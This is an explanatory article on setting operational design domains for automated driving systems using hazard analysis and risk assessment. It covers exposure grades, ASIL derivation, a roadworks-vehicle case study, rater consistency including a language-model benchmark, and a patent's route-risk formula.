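# Choosing operational design domains by hazard and risk analysis: how exposure to hazardous conditions is estimated and used

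## What are an operational design domain and a hazard analysis?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task while the system is engaged, with no human supervising. Its sensors and software limit it to certain roads, speeds and kinds of weather. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions its developers designed it to drive in. For example, a robotaxi's ODD may be limited to one part of a city, and another car's to motorway traffic jams.

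Choosing the ODD is partly a safety decision. Including more conditions lets the vehicle provide more service, but the system may fail in any of them. Developers can make this choice using hazard and risk analysis, which combines how often the vehicle would meet a dangerous condition, how badly the system copes with it and how severely people could be hurt. The car industry had one such procedure, hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA), before it had automated driving. HARA is part of ISO 26262, a safety standard that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first issued in 2011.

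### The operational design domain

SAE International, an engineering association, gives the usual definition of the ODD in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), known as J3016. It defines the ODD as the operating conditions under which a given driving automation system, or a feature of one, is "specifically designed to function". The definition includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road characteristics that must be present or absent. J3016 also sorts driving automation into six levels and reserves the term ADS for the top three. At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system handles its own failures and the limits of its ODD. A Level 5 system has no ODD limits, although SAE International accepts that white-out snow, flooded roads or glare ice could halt the vehicle until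 conditions clear.

This definition describes design intent and includes no test of safety, and SAE International states that J3016 imposes no requirements. A footnote adds that an ODD may reflect business considerations unrelated to technical limits, such as revenue potential. A published ODD is therefore a claim by the manufacturer, and someone still has to show that the system is safe enough in every condition the ODD covers. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (Shakeri, 2024) includes safety in its definition. It defines the ODD as the subset of the wider operational domain (all the terrain, roads, weather and traffic that vehicles meet) in which engineers have designed a particular system to operate safely.

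Shakeri's worked example is a system that may drive only on motorways, where pedestrians are prohibited, at up to 60 km/h. Adding a region, such as Germany, and a weather limit, such as rain below 2.5 mm an hour, would describe a plausible traffic-jam function for a private car. ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), numbered ISO 34503, gives developers a common scheme for writing down such conditions. Its three top-level classes are scenery elements, which stay in one place; environmental conditions, which cover weather, light, airborne particles and connectivity; and dynamic elements, which are whatever moves, including the automated vehicle itself.

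| Condition in the example | Class in ISO 34503 | Place within the class |
|---|---|---|
| Germany only | Scenery elements | Zones: regions or states |
| Motorways only | Scenery elements | Drivable area: type |
| Rain below 2.5 mm/h | Environmental conditions | Weather: rainfall |
| No pedestrians | Dynamic elements | Traffic agents |
| Vehicle speed up to 60 km/h | Dynamic elements | Subject vehicle |

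The level of detail matters because when a developer names a broad attribute, ISO counts everything beneath it as part of the ODD. A developer who writes "rainfall" without a figure has therefore included cloudbursts. Naming a zone likewise includes everything inside it that the developer does not expressly exclude, so "Germany" includes every motorway tunnel and roadworks site in the country. Conditions can also depend on one another, as in one of ISO's examples, where an ADS may drive at 70 km/h in the dry but only at 40 km/h in rain.

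All of this specifies the system, and ISO has separate terms for the actual road. The target operational domain is the set of real conditions where the vehicle is deployed, and the current operational domain is the set of conditions around the vehicle at a given moment. ISO acknowledges that in practice no ODD definition will cover every occurrence in the target domain. For example, the law bars pedestrians from motorways, but a driver whose car has broken down may still be standing on the carriageway. Shakeri's formal version of the pedestrian condition in the example requires that no pedestrian be present, so this person's appearance puts the vehicle outside its ODD.

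An ODD exit occurs when conditions stop matching the ODD while the ADS is driving. The system must then hand over to a person, continue in a reduced mode or try to reach a minimal risk condition, which is a stable stopped state. A brief mismatch need not count as an exit. For example, SAE International describes a motorway feature that requires visible lane lines but crosses a short stretch of faded ones by relying on its map and the vehicle ahead.

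### Hazard analysis, step by step

Neither J3016 nor ISO 34503 specifies where a developer should draw the boundary of an operational design domain, but HARA can supply some of the reasons for drawing it in a particular place. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), the concept-phase part of ISO 26262, sets the order of the steps, and Schildbach's *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles* (2018) explains them for automated vehicles. The steps can be illustrated with one hazard, in which the car turns out of its lane when it should be going straight.

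The work begins with an item definition, which describes the function at the level of the whole vehicle. It covers the nominal behaviour, the system's limits and its interactions with its surroundings. The choice of hardware and software comes later. For the traffic-jam function, the item definition would include the ODD and state that the ADS keeps the car in its lane and at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead. Schildbach warns that this step is already hard for an automated vehicle, because the number of requirements grows with the variety of roads, weather and other road users.

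Analysts then list the ways in which the item could malfunction. They may brainstorm, consult field data or ask how each function could fail. Graubohm, Stolte and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Efficient Hazard Identification in the Concept Phase of Driverless Vehicle Development*, list nine sources of an unwanted turn out of the lane, among them inaccurate lane detection, a path-planning error, a wrong steering signal and a defective wheel. These all look alike to an observer outside the car, so pairing every malfunction with every driving situation produces many duplicates. Graubohm and colleagues cite an earlier project, on an unmanned vehicle that protects roadworks on the hard shoulder, in which this method generated more than 21,000 potentially hazardous scenarios. They propose starting from the visible deviation instead. For ten driving situations, analysts would then have ten cases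 to judge instead of the ninety produced by nine separate malfunctions.

Analysts next select the relevant operational situations from inside the ODD, including foreseeable misuse. An operational situation is a circumstance that can occur during a vehicle's life. For the traffic-jam function, one might be driving at 10 km/h beside an empty lane, and another might be driving at 60 km/h beside a lorry in light rain. A hazard combined with a situation in which it can cause harm is a hazardous event. Leaving the lane is a hazardous event when the lorry is alongside, but may not be when the next lane is empty.

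Each hazardous event receives three ratings. Severity (S) is how badly people could be hurt, from S0 for no injuries to S3 for fatal ones. A collision with a lorry at 60 km/h would probably be rated S3. Exposure (E) is how often, or for what share of operating time, the vehicle is in the situation, and it runs from E0 to E4. Part 1 of the series, ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), defines exposure by the situation and not the failure, so the rating covers time spent beside lorries in the rain, whether or not the steering ever fails.

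Controllability (C) rates how likely the people involved are to avert the harm by reacting in time, from C0 to C3, the worst. Schildbach argues that the rating will generally rise to C3 for an ADS, compared with an ordinary car, because the person on board may have no driver training or may be unable to see. ISO's definition also counts people near the vehicle, so an analyst could in principle give credit for the lorry driver's braking, though a lorry driver has very little time to react to a car that swerves in from alongside. If controllability is C3 and most of the collisions under study could kill, exposure is often the only rating that can still vary.

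The three ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A to D, which sets how rigorous the safety measures must be. The mildest combinations need only ordinary quality management (QM). The analysts then write a safety goal for the hazardous event, in this case that the ADS must not unintentionally steer the car out of its lane, and give it the event's ASIL. Engineers later derive detailed requirements from the safety goals, and a requirement that serves several goals gets the highest of their ASILs.

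According to Schildbach, a safety goal usually aims to prevent the malfunction, reduce the severity of the event or make it easier to control. Schildbach does not list lowering exposure. In the procedure, analysts treat exposure as a fact about how people will use the vehicle. A developer can change it only by changing that use, which for an ADS means changing the ODD.

### Faults and performance limits

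In the example so far, the car has left its lane because something broke. ISO 26262 covers only hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems, and expressly excludes the systems' nominal performance. This restriction made sense for the kind of equipment ISO wrote the standard for, such as airbags and stability control, because the safety of its intended behaviour was, as Schildbach notes, a trivial or minor matter.

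An ADS can leave its lane even when every component works. For example, low sun on wet asphalt may wash out the lane lines in the camera image, so the software follows a seam of tar instead. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2022), numbered ISO 21448, covers such cases. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by functional insufficiencies. An insufficiency may be in the specification, if it doesn't account for tar seams, or in performance, if the camera cannot distinguish a seam from a painted line. The standard also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, but excludes the faults that ISO 26262 already addresses.

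The two standards share much of their method. Graubohm and colleagues note that ISO 21448 adopts the hazard identification of ISO 26262 and attributes the unintended behaviour to triggering events such as glare. ISO lists the concept-phase part of ISO 26262 as "to be revised" and gave ISO 21448 the same status in October 2025.

Anyone choosing an ODD needs to consider both faults and performance limits, because the same condition can contribute to risk in two ways. If a steering motor seizes while it is raining, the wet road makes the outcome worse, but the rain did not cause the fault. If rain hides the lane lines, the rain itself causes the failure. The conditional failure rate, meaning how often the ADS fails dangerously while a given condition is present, may then be many times the average over all driving, and an estimate that treats rain and failure as independent will be too low. An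 analyst who looked only for faults could therefore judge rain harmless, while looking only for performance limits would miss the seized motor, which is dangerous beside a lorry in any weather.

### How the ODD and the analysis shape each other

The ODD determines much of the content of the hazard analysis before anyone assigns ratings. ASAM, a standards association for automation and measuring systems, treats the scenarios that a vehicle may encounter as a function of its ODD. Its examples are a low-speed shuttle, whose urban routes include pedestrians and cyclists, and a motorway system whose ODD is a four-lane divided road in dry conditions. The ODD also affects what the unwanted turn out of the lane can lead to. Graubohm and colleagues study this turn on a two-lane road, where it can cause a crash with an oncoming car. An ODD of divided motorways largely rules out that crash but leaves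 collisions with barriers and with traffic going the same way.

The analysis can also change the ODD. If the traffic-jam function leaves its lane too often in light rain, its developer can improve the camera, lower the permitted speed in rain or exclude rain altogether. The last two remedies shrink the ODD. ISO 21448 includes functional restrictions among its measures, followed by an update of the specification, so developers have to repeat the analysis for the narrower function. ISO 34503 also allows the ODD to grow or shrink during development. For this reason, Graubohm and colleagues want hazard analysis to begin early, while developers can still change the system's boundaries cheaply. Schildbach adds that restricting a vehicle to specific, well-defined environments makes it easier to describe in an item definition.

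This loop has a weakness, because excluding rain from the ODD removes it from the analysts' list of ordinary driving situations, but the car can still encounter rain. If a shower begins during a trip, the car must leave the traffic or stop in it, which creates other hazards. Excluding a condition therefore lowers exposure only to the extent that the vehicle avoids the condition or gets out of it quickly. ISO accordingly calls for risk mitigation wherever the target operational domain extends beyond the ODD, and for tests inside, at and outside the ODD's boundary.

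The same estimate of exposure can be used to argue for allowing a condition or for excluding it. Suppose rain above 2.5 mm an hour fills 1% of motorway driving time in the chosen region. One engineer might propose allowing it, arguing that so small a share can add little to the total risk, while another might propose excluding it because the company would lose only 1% of its service. Both arguments need evidence of how the ADS behaves in such rain and how bad the resulting crashes would be, and both depend on the 1% being right for the roads and seasons in which the cars will drive. How much of the decision can an estimate of exposure justify, and what other evidence is needed?

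## How is exposure graded, and how much does the grade matter?

An analyst who follows ISO 26262 converts an exposure estimate, such as 1% of motorway time in heavy rain, into one of five grades, E0 to E4, and uses the grade, not the percentage, in the risk rating. The boundary between E2 and E3 is at 1%, so a slightly drier year would put heavy rain in the lower grade and could reduce the required integrity level.

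### Two ways to read the scale

The scale has one set of bands for the share of operating time and another for frequency. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists the five grades in a safety study of lane-centring systems. *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment* (Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues, 2017) gives the frequency bands from the 2011 edition of the standard.

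| Grade | Probability | Share of operating time | Frequency of occurrence |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | Incredible | No band | No band |
| E1 | Very low | No figure | Less than once a year for the great majority of drivers |
| E2 | Low | Below 1% | A few times a year for the great majority of drivers |
| E3 | Medium | 1% to 10% | Once a month or more for an average driver |
| E4 | High | Above 10% | On almost every drive, on average |

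The bands are in an informative annex of ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), so they are guidance, not requirements. As worded, though, E1 and E2 have to hold for the great majority of drivers, so an analyst can't use a national average to justify E1 for icy roads if many drivers live in the mountains.

Which column applies depends on when a fault takes effect. The consultancy Kugler Maag recommends the time share for faults that take effect immediately, such as headlights going out on a dark road. A headlight failure is dangerous only if it happens in the dark, and the chance of that is the share of driving time spent in the dark. Kugler Maag recommends the frequency column for faults such as a failed airbag, which can go unnoticed and does no harm until there is a crash. The risk then depends on how often crashes occur while the fault is still there.

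Grading exposure by duration and by frequency can give results two grades apart. Suppose a car spends five seconds on a railway level crossing during every half-hour commute. The crossing takes up about 0.3% of driving time, which is E2, but it occurs on every drive, which is E4. E2 is the better grade for a steering motor that seizes, because the motor would have to seize within those five seconds. If a train-detecting sensor failed unnoticed last week, E4 is better, because the car now drives onto every crossing without it. Software that cannot recognise a certain type of barrier is like the failed sensor, because this performance limit is present on every trip and matters whenever such a barrier appears.

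The frequency bands are based on occurrences per driver, which suits private cars better than robotaxis. According to Kugler Maag, analysts often assume that a passenger car operates for 400 hours a year. A situation that arises once in 450 hours would then occur less than once a year and get E1. A robotaxi that drives 16 hours a day operates for 5,840 hours a year and would encounter the same situation about 13 times, which is E3, even though both vehicles spend the same share of their operating time in it.

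Analysts don't have to work out every grade from scratch. VDA (2023), the German car industry's association, sells a catalogue called VDA 702, in which experts have used several data sources to grade situations by duration and by frequency. The catalogue deals mainly with ordinary cars. Kugler Maag points out that its ratings are not binding, because the manufacturer remains responsible for assessing its own case. SAE International also publishes a guide to ASIL classification, J2980, but Khastgir and colleagues found no guidance on exposure in its 2015 edition.

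A developer who uses a ready-made grade also assumes ordinary human driving. *The Quantitative Risk Norm* (Warg, Johansson and colleagues, 2020) points out that the situations an ADS meets depend partly on its own earlier decisions. A developer with suitable driving data can estimate the share directly, but must still assign the result to one of the five grades.

### From the grade to the integrity level

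Schildbach gives the rule for deriving the ASIL as a sum:

- S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D
- S + E + C = 9 gives ASIL C
- S + E + C = 8 gives ASIL B
- S + E + C = 7 gives ASIL A

A lower sum gives QM, as does a zero in any of the three ratings. This rule reproduces every cell of the official table, which can be made smaller by putting combinations with equal sums in the same column.

| Exposure | S3 and C3 | S3 and C2, or S2 and C3 | S3 and C1, S2 and C2, or S1 and C3 | S2 and C1, or S1 and C2 | S1 and C1 |
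|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E4 | D | C | B | A | QM |
| E3 | C | B | A | QM | QM |
| E2 | B | A | QM | QM | QM |
| E1 | A | QM | QM | QM | QM |

An ADS swerving into a lorry at motorway speed is an event rated S3 and C3. If the vehicle spends more than 10% of its time beside lorries, exposure is E4, the sum is 10 and the result is ASIL D. The result falls to ASIL C at E3, B at E2 and A at E1, so exposure alone can move the worst kind of event across all four integrity levels. Because the rule only adds the three ratings, this fatal and uncontrollable event at E1 gets the same ASIL as an everyday event that causes light injuries and that nine people in ten could avoid.

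The ASIL affects both hardware targets and software testing. For random hardware failures that violate a safety goal, Schildbach gives a target rate of 10 per billion hours at ASIL D and 100 per billion hours at both C and B. In the lorry example, going from E4 to E3 therefore permits ten times as many of these failures, while going from E3 to E2 does not change the target. For software unit testing, Khastgir and colleagues report that the 2011 edition highly recommends deliberate fault injection only at ASIL D, and back-to-back comparison of model and code only at C and D. They add that such work is expensive, which biases the industry towards lower ASILs and can make ratings inconsistent.

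The exposure grades are coarse, given these consequences. A vehicle that spends 11% of its time beside lorries and one that spends 9% differ by less than a fifth in exposure, but their hardware targets differ by a factor of ten. A vehicle that is always beside lorries gets the same grade as the one at 11%.

Sometimes, however, a lower grade changes nothing, because each hazard takes the highest ASIL it receives in any situation. NHTSA's study of lane centring rated five hazards in 48 driving scenarios, which combined vehicle speed, road type, manoeuvre and the presence of pedestrians. It assumed C3 for Levels 4 and 5. Ordinary driving at speed on a main road is E4, so all five hazards were rated ASIL D for those levels, although the one about handing control to a person applies only where somebody can take over. Once dry-weather driving has set the goal of staying in lane at ASIL D, grading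 heavy rain as E2 or E3 makes no difference to that goal. The grade of a rare situation affects the outcome mainly when the hazard is dangerous only in that situation, such as failing to detect a train at a level crossing.

### How the framing changes the grade

Analysts can change the exposure grade by dividing driving into narrower situations. Suppose motorway driving in rain fills 12% of operating time, which is E4. With S3 and C3, it requires ASIL D. An analyst could divide it by daylight and traffic density into four situations of 3% each, which are all E3 and require at most ASIL C. If it were divided into thirteen equal situations, each would fill less than 1% of operating time and require at most ASIL B. The vehicle would still spend 12% of its operating time on motorways in rain, and the chance of a fault occurring during that time would be unchanged.

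ISO 26262 does not allow this. Analysts must make sure that the level of detail in their list of situations does not inappropriately lower the ASIL of a safety goal, and a note suggests grouping similar situations. The word "inappropriately" leaves room for judgement, since there are good reasons to split some situations. If a lorry is alongside for 3% of the time and the next lane is empty for the other 9%, a swerve has quite different consequences in the two cases, and E3 is a fair grade for the dangerous one. Kugler Maag's rule of thumb, that analysts can combine hazardous events with the same three ratings, works as a test here. The four rainy situations are all rated S3, E3 and C3, so they belong together, and their combined share of 12% returns the grade to E4.

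The denominator can move the grade in the other direction. For an ADS, the relevant share is the time spent in the condition inside the ODD divided by all the time spent inside the ODD. Suppose road works fill 2% of all driving, the ODD covers 15% of all driving, and every one of the road works lies inside it. Their share of driving in the ODD is then

2% ÷ 15% ≈ 13%.

The grade rises from E3 to E4, and an event with S3 and C3 goes from ASIL C to D. The road works' share of driving inside the ODD would still be 2% if they were spread evenly over all driving, and zero if they were all outside the ODD. A narrow ODD therefore raises the exposure grade of hazardous conditions concentrated in it.

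For a private car, an analyst could defend dividing by either the car's operating time or the ADS's. At 400 hours of operation a year, the car spends 8 hours in road works and the ADS drives for 60 hours. Those 8 hours are 2% of the car's operating time and 13% of the ADS's. Kugler Maag advises against automatically using vehicle operating time as the basis, giving the example of a control unit that runs permanently. By the same logic, a system that runs only part of the time needs its own, smaller total. Any claim about how safe the ADS is per hour of its own driving should also use that smaller total. The choice hardly matters for a robotaxi that never leaves its ODD, but it does when a developer borrows a grade from a catalogue for cars in general.

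### A real case: the unmanned roadworks vehicle

Companies rarely publish their hazard analyses, which makes it hard to see how they grade exposure in practice. *Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment for an Automated Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (Stolte, Bagschik and colleagues, 2017) contains a complete analysis, with a reason for each rating. It covers the unmanned roadworks vehicle that Graubohm and colleagues mention. This vehicle follows a works vehicle along the hard shoulders of German motorways at up to 12 km/h. It normally stays about 90 m behind, but closes to about 10 m to pass the lanes where traffic joins or leaves. A human driver takes it to and from the site.

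Their final table has 59 rows, with these exposure grades:

| Grade | Rows | Typical reason |
|---|---|---|
| E4 | 35 | The situation occurs on every deployment |
| E3 | 0 | – |
| E2 | 4 | Obstacles appear on the hard shoulder about once a week, and more rarely between the two vehicles |
| E1 | 2 | Another vehicle seldom drives slowly along the hard shoulder for long |
| E0 | 18 | No hazard (16 rows), or the operating instructions forbid the situation (2 rows) |

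Every ASIL in the analysis comes from a row with E4. Those 35 rows range from QM to D, so the differences among them are due entirely to severity and controllability. This is expected from the denominator effect, because the ODD is so narrow that its typical dangers, such as fast traffic in the next lane, are present whenever the vehicle is working.

The analysts justified E4 by frequency ("occurs on each deployment"), even for unwanted steering, which acts at once. Passing a joining lane takes up only part of a shift, so grading by share of time might have given E3. The safety goal would still have been ASIL D, because the same steering fault is also rated D on the ordinary hard shoulder, where the vehicle does most of its work.

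Exposure made a difference in six of the other rows, where a grade of E4 would have produced an ASIL instead of QM. In two of them, the vehicle follows the wrong leader out of its permitted area. Both would have been ASIL B at E4, and the analysts justified E1 with a single sentence, that such a leader "occurs very rarely". In two more, a person stands between the unmanned vehicle and a car that has stopped in front of it. Both would have been ASIL A at E4. Their exposure grades are the best supported of the six, because the project had investigated how often vehicles make emergency stops on the hard shoulder. Even if the analysts had applied the weekly figure directly and chosen E3, these two rows would still have been QM.

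The E0 grades in the last two rows are more doubtful. These rows describe the vehicle driving itself along the hard shoulder with no leading vehicle, which would also have been ASIL B at E4. The analysts chose E0 because the operating instructions prohibit starting automated operation without a leader. But a prohibition lowers exposure only if the road workers obey it, and a HARA has to consider foreseeable misuse. A developer who excludes a condition from an ODD on paper and then grades it as incredible also assumes that the exclusion will be obeyed. The E0 grades had limited consequences in this project because the analysts still wrote a safety goal requiring the vehicle to detect a missing leader and stop, although that goal carries no ASIL.

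Stolte and colleagues also show how to split a situation without lowering its exposure. They often assessed traffic in the next lane twice, once as a convoy of lorries and once as moving cars. In the convoy, the lorry ahead may block a driver's view, but the vehicles would only touch lightly (S2, C2). Car drivers can see the obstacle easily, but the collision would be worse (S3, C1). Both situations kept the E4 exposure grade, and in most cases both were rated ASIL B.

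### Do different raters reach the same grade?

Khastgir and colleagues tested the consistency of ratings in a workshop with twelve practitioners from Europe and North America, eight of them specialists in functional safety. Three groups of four rated two hazardous events for a driverless pod with a top speed of 25 km/h over four rounds, and some participants changed groups after the first and third. In the first round, the groups rated a collision with a pedestrian or cyclist ASIL A, B and C. In the second round, two groups rated it ASIL C and the other rated it QM.

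Before the third round, the researchers handed out rules for rating severity and controllability. They wrote none for exposure because they and other experts had concluded that it would almost certainly be E4. But for the collision, the groups disagreed more about exposure than about severity or controllability. Each group kept the same members and the same exposure grade between the second and third rounds, so the disagreement was between groups rather than within them.

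Three groups are too few to measure how often experts disagree, and the task probably made agreement harder. "Pod travels into pedestrian / cyclist" describes a collision but not the operational situation, so each group had to imagine where the pod was driving and how many people were nearby. Participants asked for more information, and one group said that experts from different cultures perceived exposure differently. Some of the disagreement may therefore come from different assumptions about the setting, which a written ODD would have settled.

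Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report much higher agreement in *SAFARI*, a language-model benchmark built from 3,000 industrial HARA cases. All the cases concern one malfunction, unintended drive force or torque, in varying traffic situations. Certified engineers produced the original analyses in workshops. Two engineers then reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the annotations, and a senior engineer settled the rest. This figure isn't comparable with the workshop results, because the reviewers were checking existing ratings, and it is easier to agree on those than on ratings made from scratch. The figure also covers written descriptions, not just grades, and Wu and colleagues give no separate figure for exposure.

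They then asked nine language models to rate 1,000 of the cases. Each model saw three similar cases as examples and was given two kinds of prompt, one of which asked it to write out its reasoning first. The main score, macro-F1, is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for all grades, and a perfect rater scores 1. Each grade's F1 score is 2PR ÷ (P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the model's uses of that grade that are correct, and recall (R) is the share of cases with that grade that the model rates correctly.

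Macro-F1 is an average that gives a rare grade as much weight as a common one. Suppose 80% of cases are E4 and the rest are spread over three other grades. A model that always answers E4 is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 0.22 because it scores zero on the other three grades. A model with a low macro-F1 can therefore still give many correct answers, though this one would not help find the rare situations.

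Wu and colleagues compared the models with a simple set of fixed rules. The rules assign an exposure grade of E4 to urban roads and highways and E3 to parking, then subtract one grade if the weather is not clear or visibility is low. Severity depends mainly on the difference in speed, and controllability on whether a driver is present and how far away the other road user is.

| Rating | Best model, macro-F1 | Fixed rules, macro-F1 | Model set-ups (of 18) that the rules beat |
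|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.318 | 0.113 | 0 |
| Severity | 0.514 | 0.444 | 12 |
| Controllability | 0.216 | 0.145 | 13 |
| ASIL | 0.261 | 0.171 | 5 |

The best models beat the rules on every rating, but none came close to reproducing the engineers' grades. Exposure is the only rating on which every model beat the rules, so road type and weather evidently explain little of how the engineers graded it. One reason may be that the cases lack the necessary facts. The share of driving in fog or on steep roads depends on where a vehicle is sold and used, and Wu and colleagues removed project names and detailed geography to protect the companies.

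The cases also don't make clear what the grade refers to. In one, a car is slowing at 40 km/h near an urban junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 m ahead, and the engineers chose E4. A scene this specific cannot take up 10% of anyone's driving time, as E4 requires. The grade makes sense only if the engineers were thinking of how often people cross in front of cars, or of urban junctions in general.

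When Wu and colleagues asked the models for written reasoning, the share of ASIL A, B or C cases that the models wrongly rated QM rose from 14.9% to 41.0%. An engineer who used that output as a first filter would have missed about two in five of the hazards that needed safety measures. The test included GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and stronger models have appeared since, so current systems may do better. Users would still have to specify the region, the denominator and the intended reading of the scale, as they would for a human rater.

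## How can a risk estimate decide which conditions to allow?

To decide whether the vehicle should drive in heavy rain at all, a developer has to estimate the risk of doing so and compare it with a limit. An integrity level isn't enough to make this decision.

### Choosing the area first

In a Huawei patent, *System, device and method of identifying and updating the operational design domain* (2022), Lee and three co-inventors describe how companies ordinarily set an ODD. A company picks an area that suits its business plan and makes a high-definition map of it. It runs basic tests in simulation or on a closed course, then briefs a safety driver on what the system can do. The vehicle drives around the area with the safety driver ready to intervene. When the company considers the testing complete, it declares the whole area the ODD, regardless of how often the safety driver had to take over.

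Lee and colleagues object that safety drivers don't know in advance which streets or weather are riskiest, so they must stay fully alert everywhere. This tires them, and they may notice an object the system missed only when a crash is imminent. Each software update also makes their knowledge of the system less reliable. The main fault for choosing an ODD is that the company has no systematic way to separate the safe parts of the area from the unsafe ones, so the interventions don't change the ODD's boundary. However, patent applicants have an interest in making existing practice look poor, and the inventors rely on safety reports that Waymo, GM and Ford published in 2017 and 2018.

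Business reasons will always influence the choice of area. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) treats robotaxi network design as an optimisation problem and measures success by served demand and profit. One of its experiments adds a cap on left turns as a "system-wide risk budget" and repeats the optimisation for each day of May 2024. A tight cap ruled out so many paths that served demand and profit both fell substantially. The cap limits exposure to one manoeuvre but includes no estimate of failure or harm. An easy left turn counts as much towards the cap as a dangerous one, so an operator could lose many trips without gaining much safety.

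Heyn, Subbiah and colleagues (2022), in *Setting AI in context*, asked 13 practitioners how they define the context in which a system will operate. Seven worked for two suppliers and four for three vehicle manufacturers; the others came from a research company and the Swedish Transport Administration. They differed on the order of work. One described starting with a use case, working out where and when it would occur, and deriving the ODD from that. Another described starting with a provisional ODD, deriving use cases from it, and adjusting the two until they matched.

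The interviewees also reported that teams don't always record their assumptions about the context as assumptions, so developers may mistake them for facts. Some descriptions are too vague to check, such as "in good weather conditions". A team can't estimate how often a vehicle will meet good weather until it has defined how much rain good weather can include.

Lee and colleagues criticise ODDs that include too much, but Heyn and colleagues found that uncertainty about the context can also make ODDs too small. Developers begin with an overly strict ODD and extend it only after proving that each small addition is safe, which can prolong development unnecessarily. Only one interviewee, in a study centred on a single supplier, suggested using the exposure ratings from HARA to decide on the ODD, but Lee and colleagues had already worked out a similar idea in detail.

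### From a proposed map to an ODD

Lee and colleagues filed their patent in January 2020 and presented the method at an IEEE conference that October. With this method, a company can still start by proposing an area that suits its business, but it evaluates the area before letting the ADS drive there.

The proposal consists of a map and ranges of environmental conditions. The map divides roads into segments, and a route is a chain of segments. The conditions include light, from 0.01 to 120,000 lux, and precipitation, from 0.1 to 200 mm an hour. Engineers divide each range into levels so they can evaluate every segment under every combination of conditions.

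A person then drives a survey vehicle through the area to record what the ADS would encounter on each segment. Stop signs and walls are fixed in place, so their probability of encounter is normally 0 or 1. Pedestrians, animals and other vehicles come and go, so each type gets a probability for each segment. Lee and colleagues call this probability exposure. The term is broader in ISO 26262, where it covers being in a whole operational situation rather than encountering one type of object.

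A survey lasting several days won't cover every kind of weather on every street. Engineers can fill the gaps by simulating the roads or altering the recorded data. For example, they can darken camera images, or imitate rain by adding noise to data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

Engineers next test the ADS on this data. They can also run it in a car that a person is driving, where it processes real sensor data but doesn't control the car. They evaluate three modules: localisation, which works out where the car is; perception, which detects and tracks objects; and planning, which chooses the car's path. The inventors offer three ways to use the results. Engineers can set a separate risk limit for each module, add the three risks and apply one limit to the total, or measure failures of the whole system. The last option is safer when the modules' failures are linked.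 If the localisation module identifies the wrong lane, the planner will probably make a mistake too, and adding separately measured risks could leave out this connection.

The final step is to compare the risk for each combination of road segment and condition with a threshold, and to remove high-risk combinations until the rest fall below it. The resulting ODD can allow different conditions on different segments. In the inventors' example, it includes one city block in clear, cloudy and lightly rainy weather, but a stretch of highway only in clear and cloudy weather. The company stores the ODD in the vehicle, which then restricts the ADS to it. If the company later obtains new software, a revised map or better pedestrian counts, it repeats the calculation, and the ODD may grow or shrink.

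### The formula and an example

The risk of a route in a given condition is a sum over all the types of object on it:

Risk = Σ (severity × exposure × likelihood of failure)

Severity is the expected loss, in dollars, if the ADS doesn't react properly to the object. Lee and colleagues suggest estimating it from past insurance payouts. They estimate that failing to react to a traffic light could cost from hundreds to millions of dollars, and that missing a "welcome" sign would cost far less. Likelihood of failure is the chance that the ADS reacts wrongly when it encounters the object.

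Analysts use HARA to determine how rigorously engineers must guard against failure. Lee and colleagues reverse this logic by measuring how often the system fails and using the result to determine where it may drive.

The following example uses invented numbers and considers only pedestrians. A collision with a pedestrian costs $2 million, and the threshold is $0.50 per trip.

| Route and weather | Pedestrian encounters per trip | Failures per encounter | Risk per trip | Result |
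|---|---|---|---|---|
| City, dry | 0.4 | 1 in 10 million | $0.08 | Allow |
| City, heavy rain | 0.4 | 2 in a million | $1.60 | Exclude |
| Motorway, heavy rain | 0.0005 | 2 in a million | $0.002 | Allow |

For the city in heavy rain, the calculation is

$2,000,000 × 0.4 × 0.000002 = $1.60.

The ADS handles pedestrians in heavy rain equally badly on both routes, but the motorway passes because pedestrians are 800 times rarer there. Lee and colleagues accept this result and note that a system restricted to divided highways could detect pedestrians poorly and still stay below the threshold. Whether the rarity of pedestrians justifies this poor performance depends on the acceptance criterion.

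The formula also gives the developer an engineering target. To bring the city route in heavy rain down to $0.50, the ADS could fail at most 0.625 times per million encounters, a little under a third of its current rate. The company can then compare the cost of that improvement with the trips it would lose by excluding rain.

The motorway result could change once the sum includes other objects. Suppose each trip involves 30 encounters with lorries, a collision with one costs $500,000, and the ADS fails in 1 of every 10 million such encounters in heavy rain. Lorries then add $1.50 to the risk, and the motorway fails too. Leaving an object type off the list can only lower the estimate, which makes the route more likely to be allowed.

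### How far to trust the dollar figure

The patent includes no results from trials on real roads, so it provides no evidence that the calculated losses match actual ones. Several parts of the calculation could also produce misleading figures.

One of these is the definition of exposure. In the example, exposure is the number of encounters per trip, so the result is an expected loss in dollars. Lee and colleagues, however, describe exposure as a "dimensionless, normalized number" proportional to the probability or frequency of an encounter. Suppose an analyst scales the numbers so that the most common object, cars at 20 encounters per trip, has an exposure of 1. Pedestrians in the city then have an exposure of 0.02, and the result for heavy rain falls from $1.60 to $0.08. The route now passes, even though its actual risk is the same. A company can still use scaled numbers to rank routes if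 it applies the same scale to all of them, but it can't compare the results with a threshold in dollars.

Using a probability instead of a count creates a similar problem on busy streets. The probability of meeting at least one pedestrian can't exceed 1, so if a vehicle meets 50 pedestrians on a trip past a railway station, an analyst who enters 1 instead of 50 underestimates the risk by a factor of 50.

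Weather can also change the exposure values. Lee and colleagues propose that surveys in different weather keep object frequencies the same as, or close to, those in the initial survey. But pedestrians may stay indoors in heavy rain or run across the road to escape it, so this assumption could make the estimate too high or too low. Warg and colleagues expect the frequency of pedestrians running across a street to vary with time and place, and would let the ADS use data for its current surroundings.

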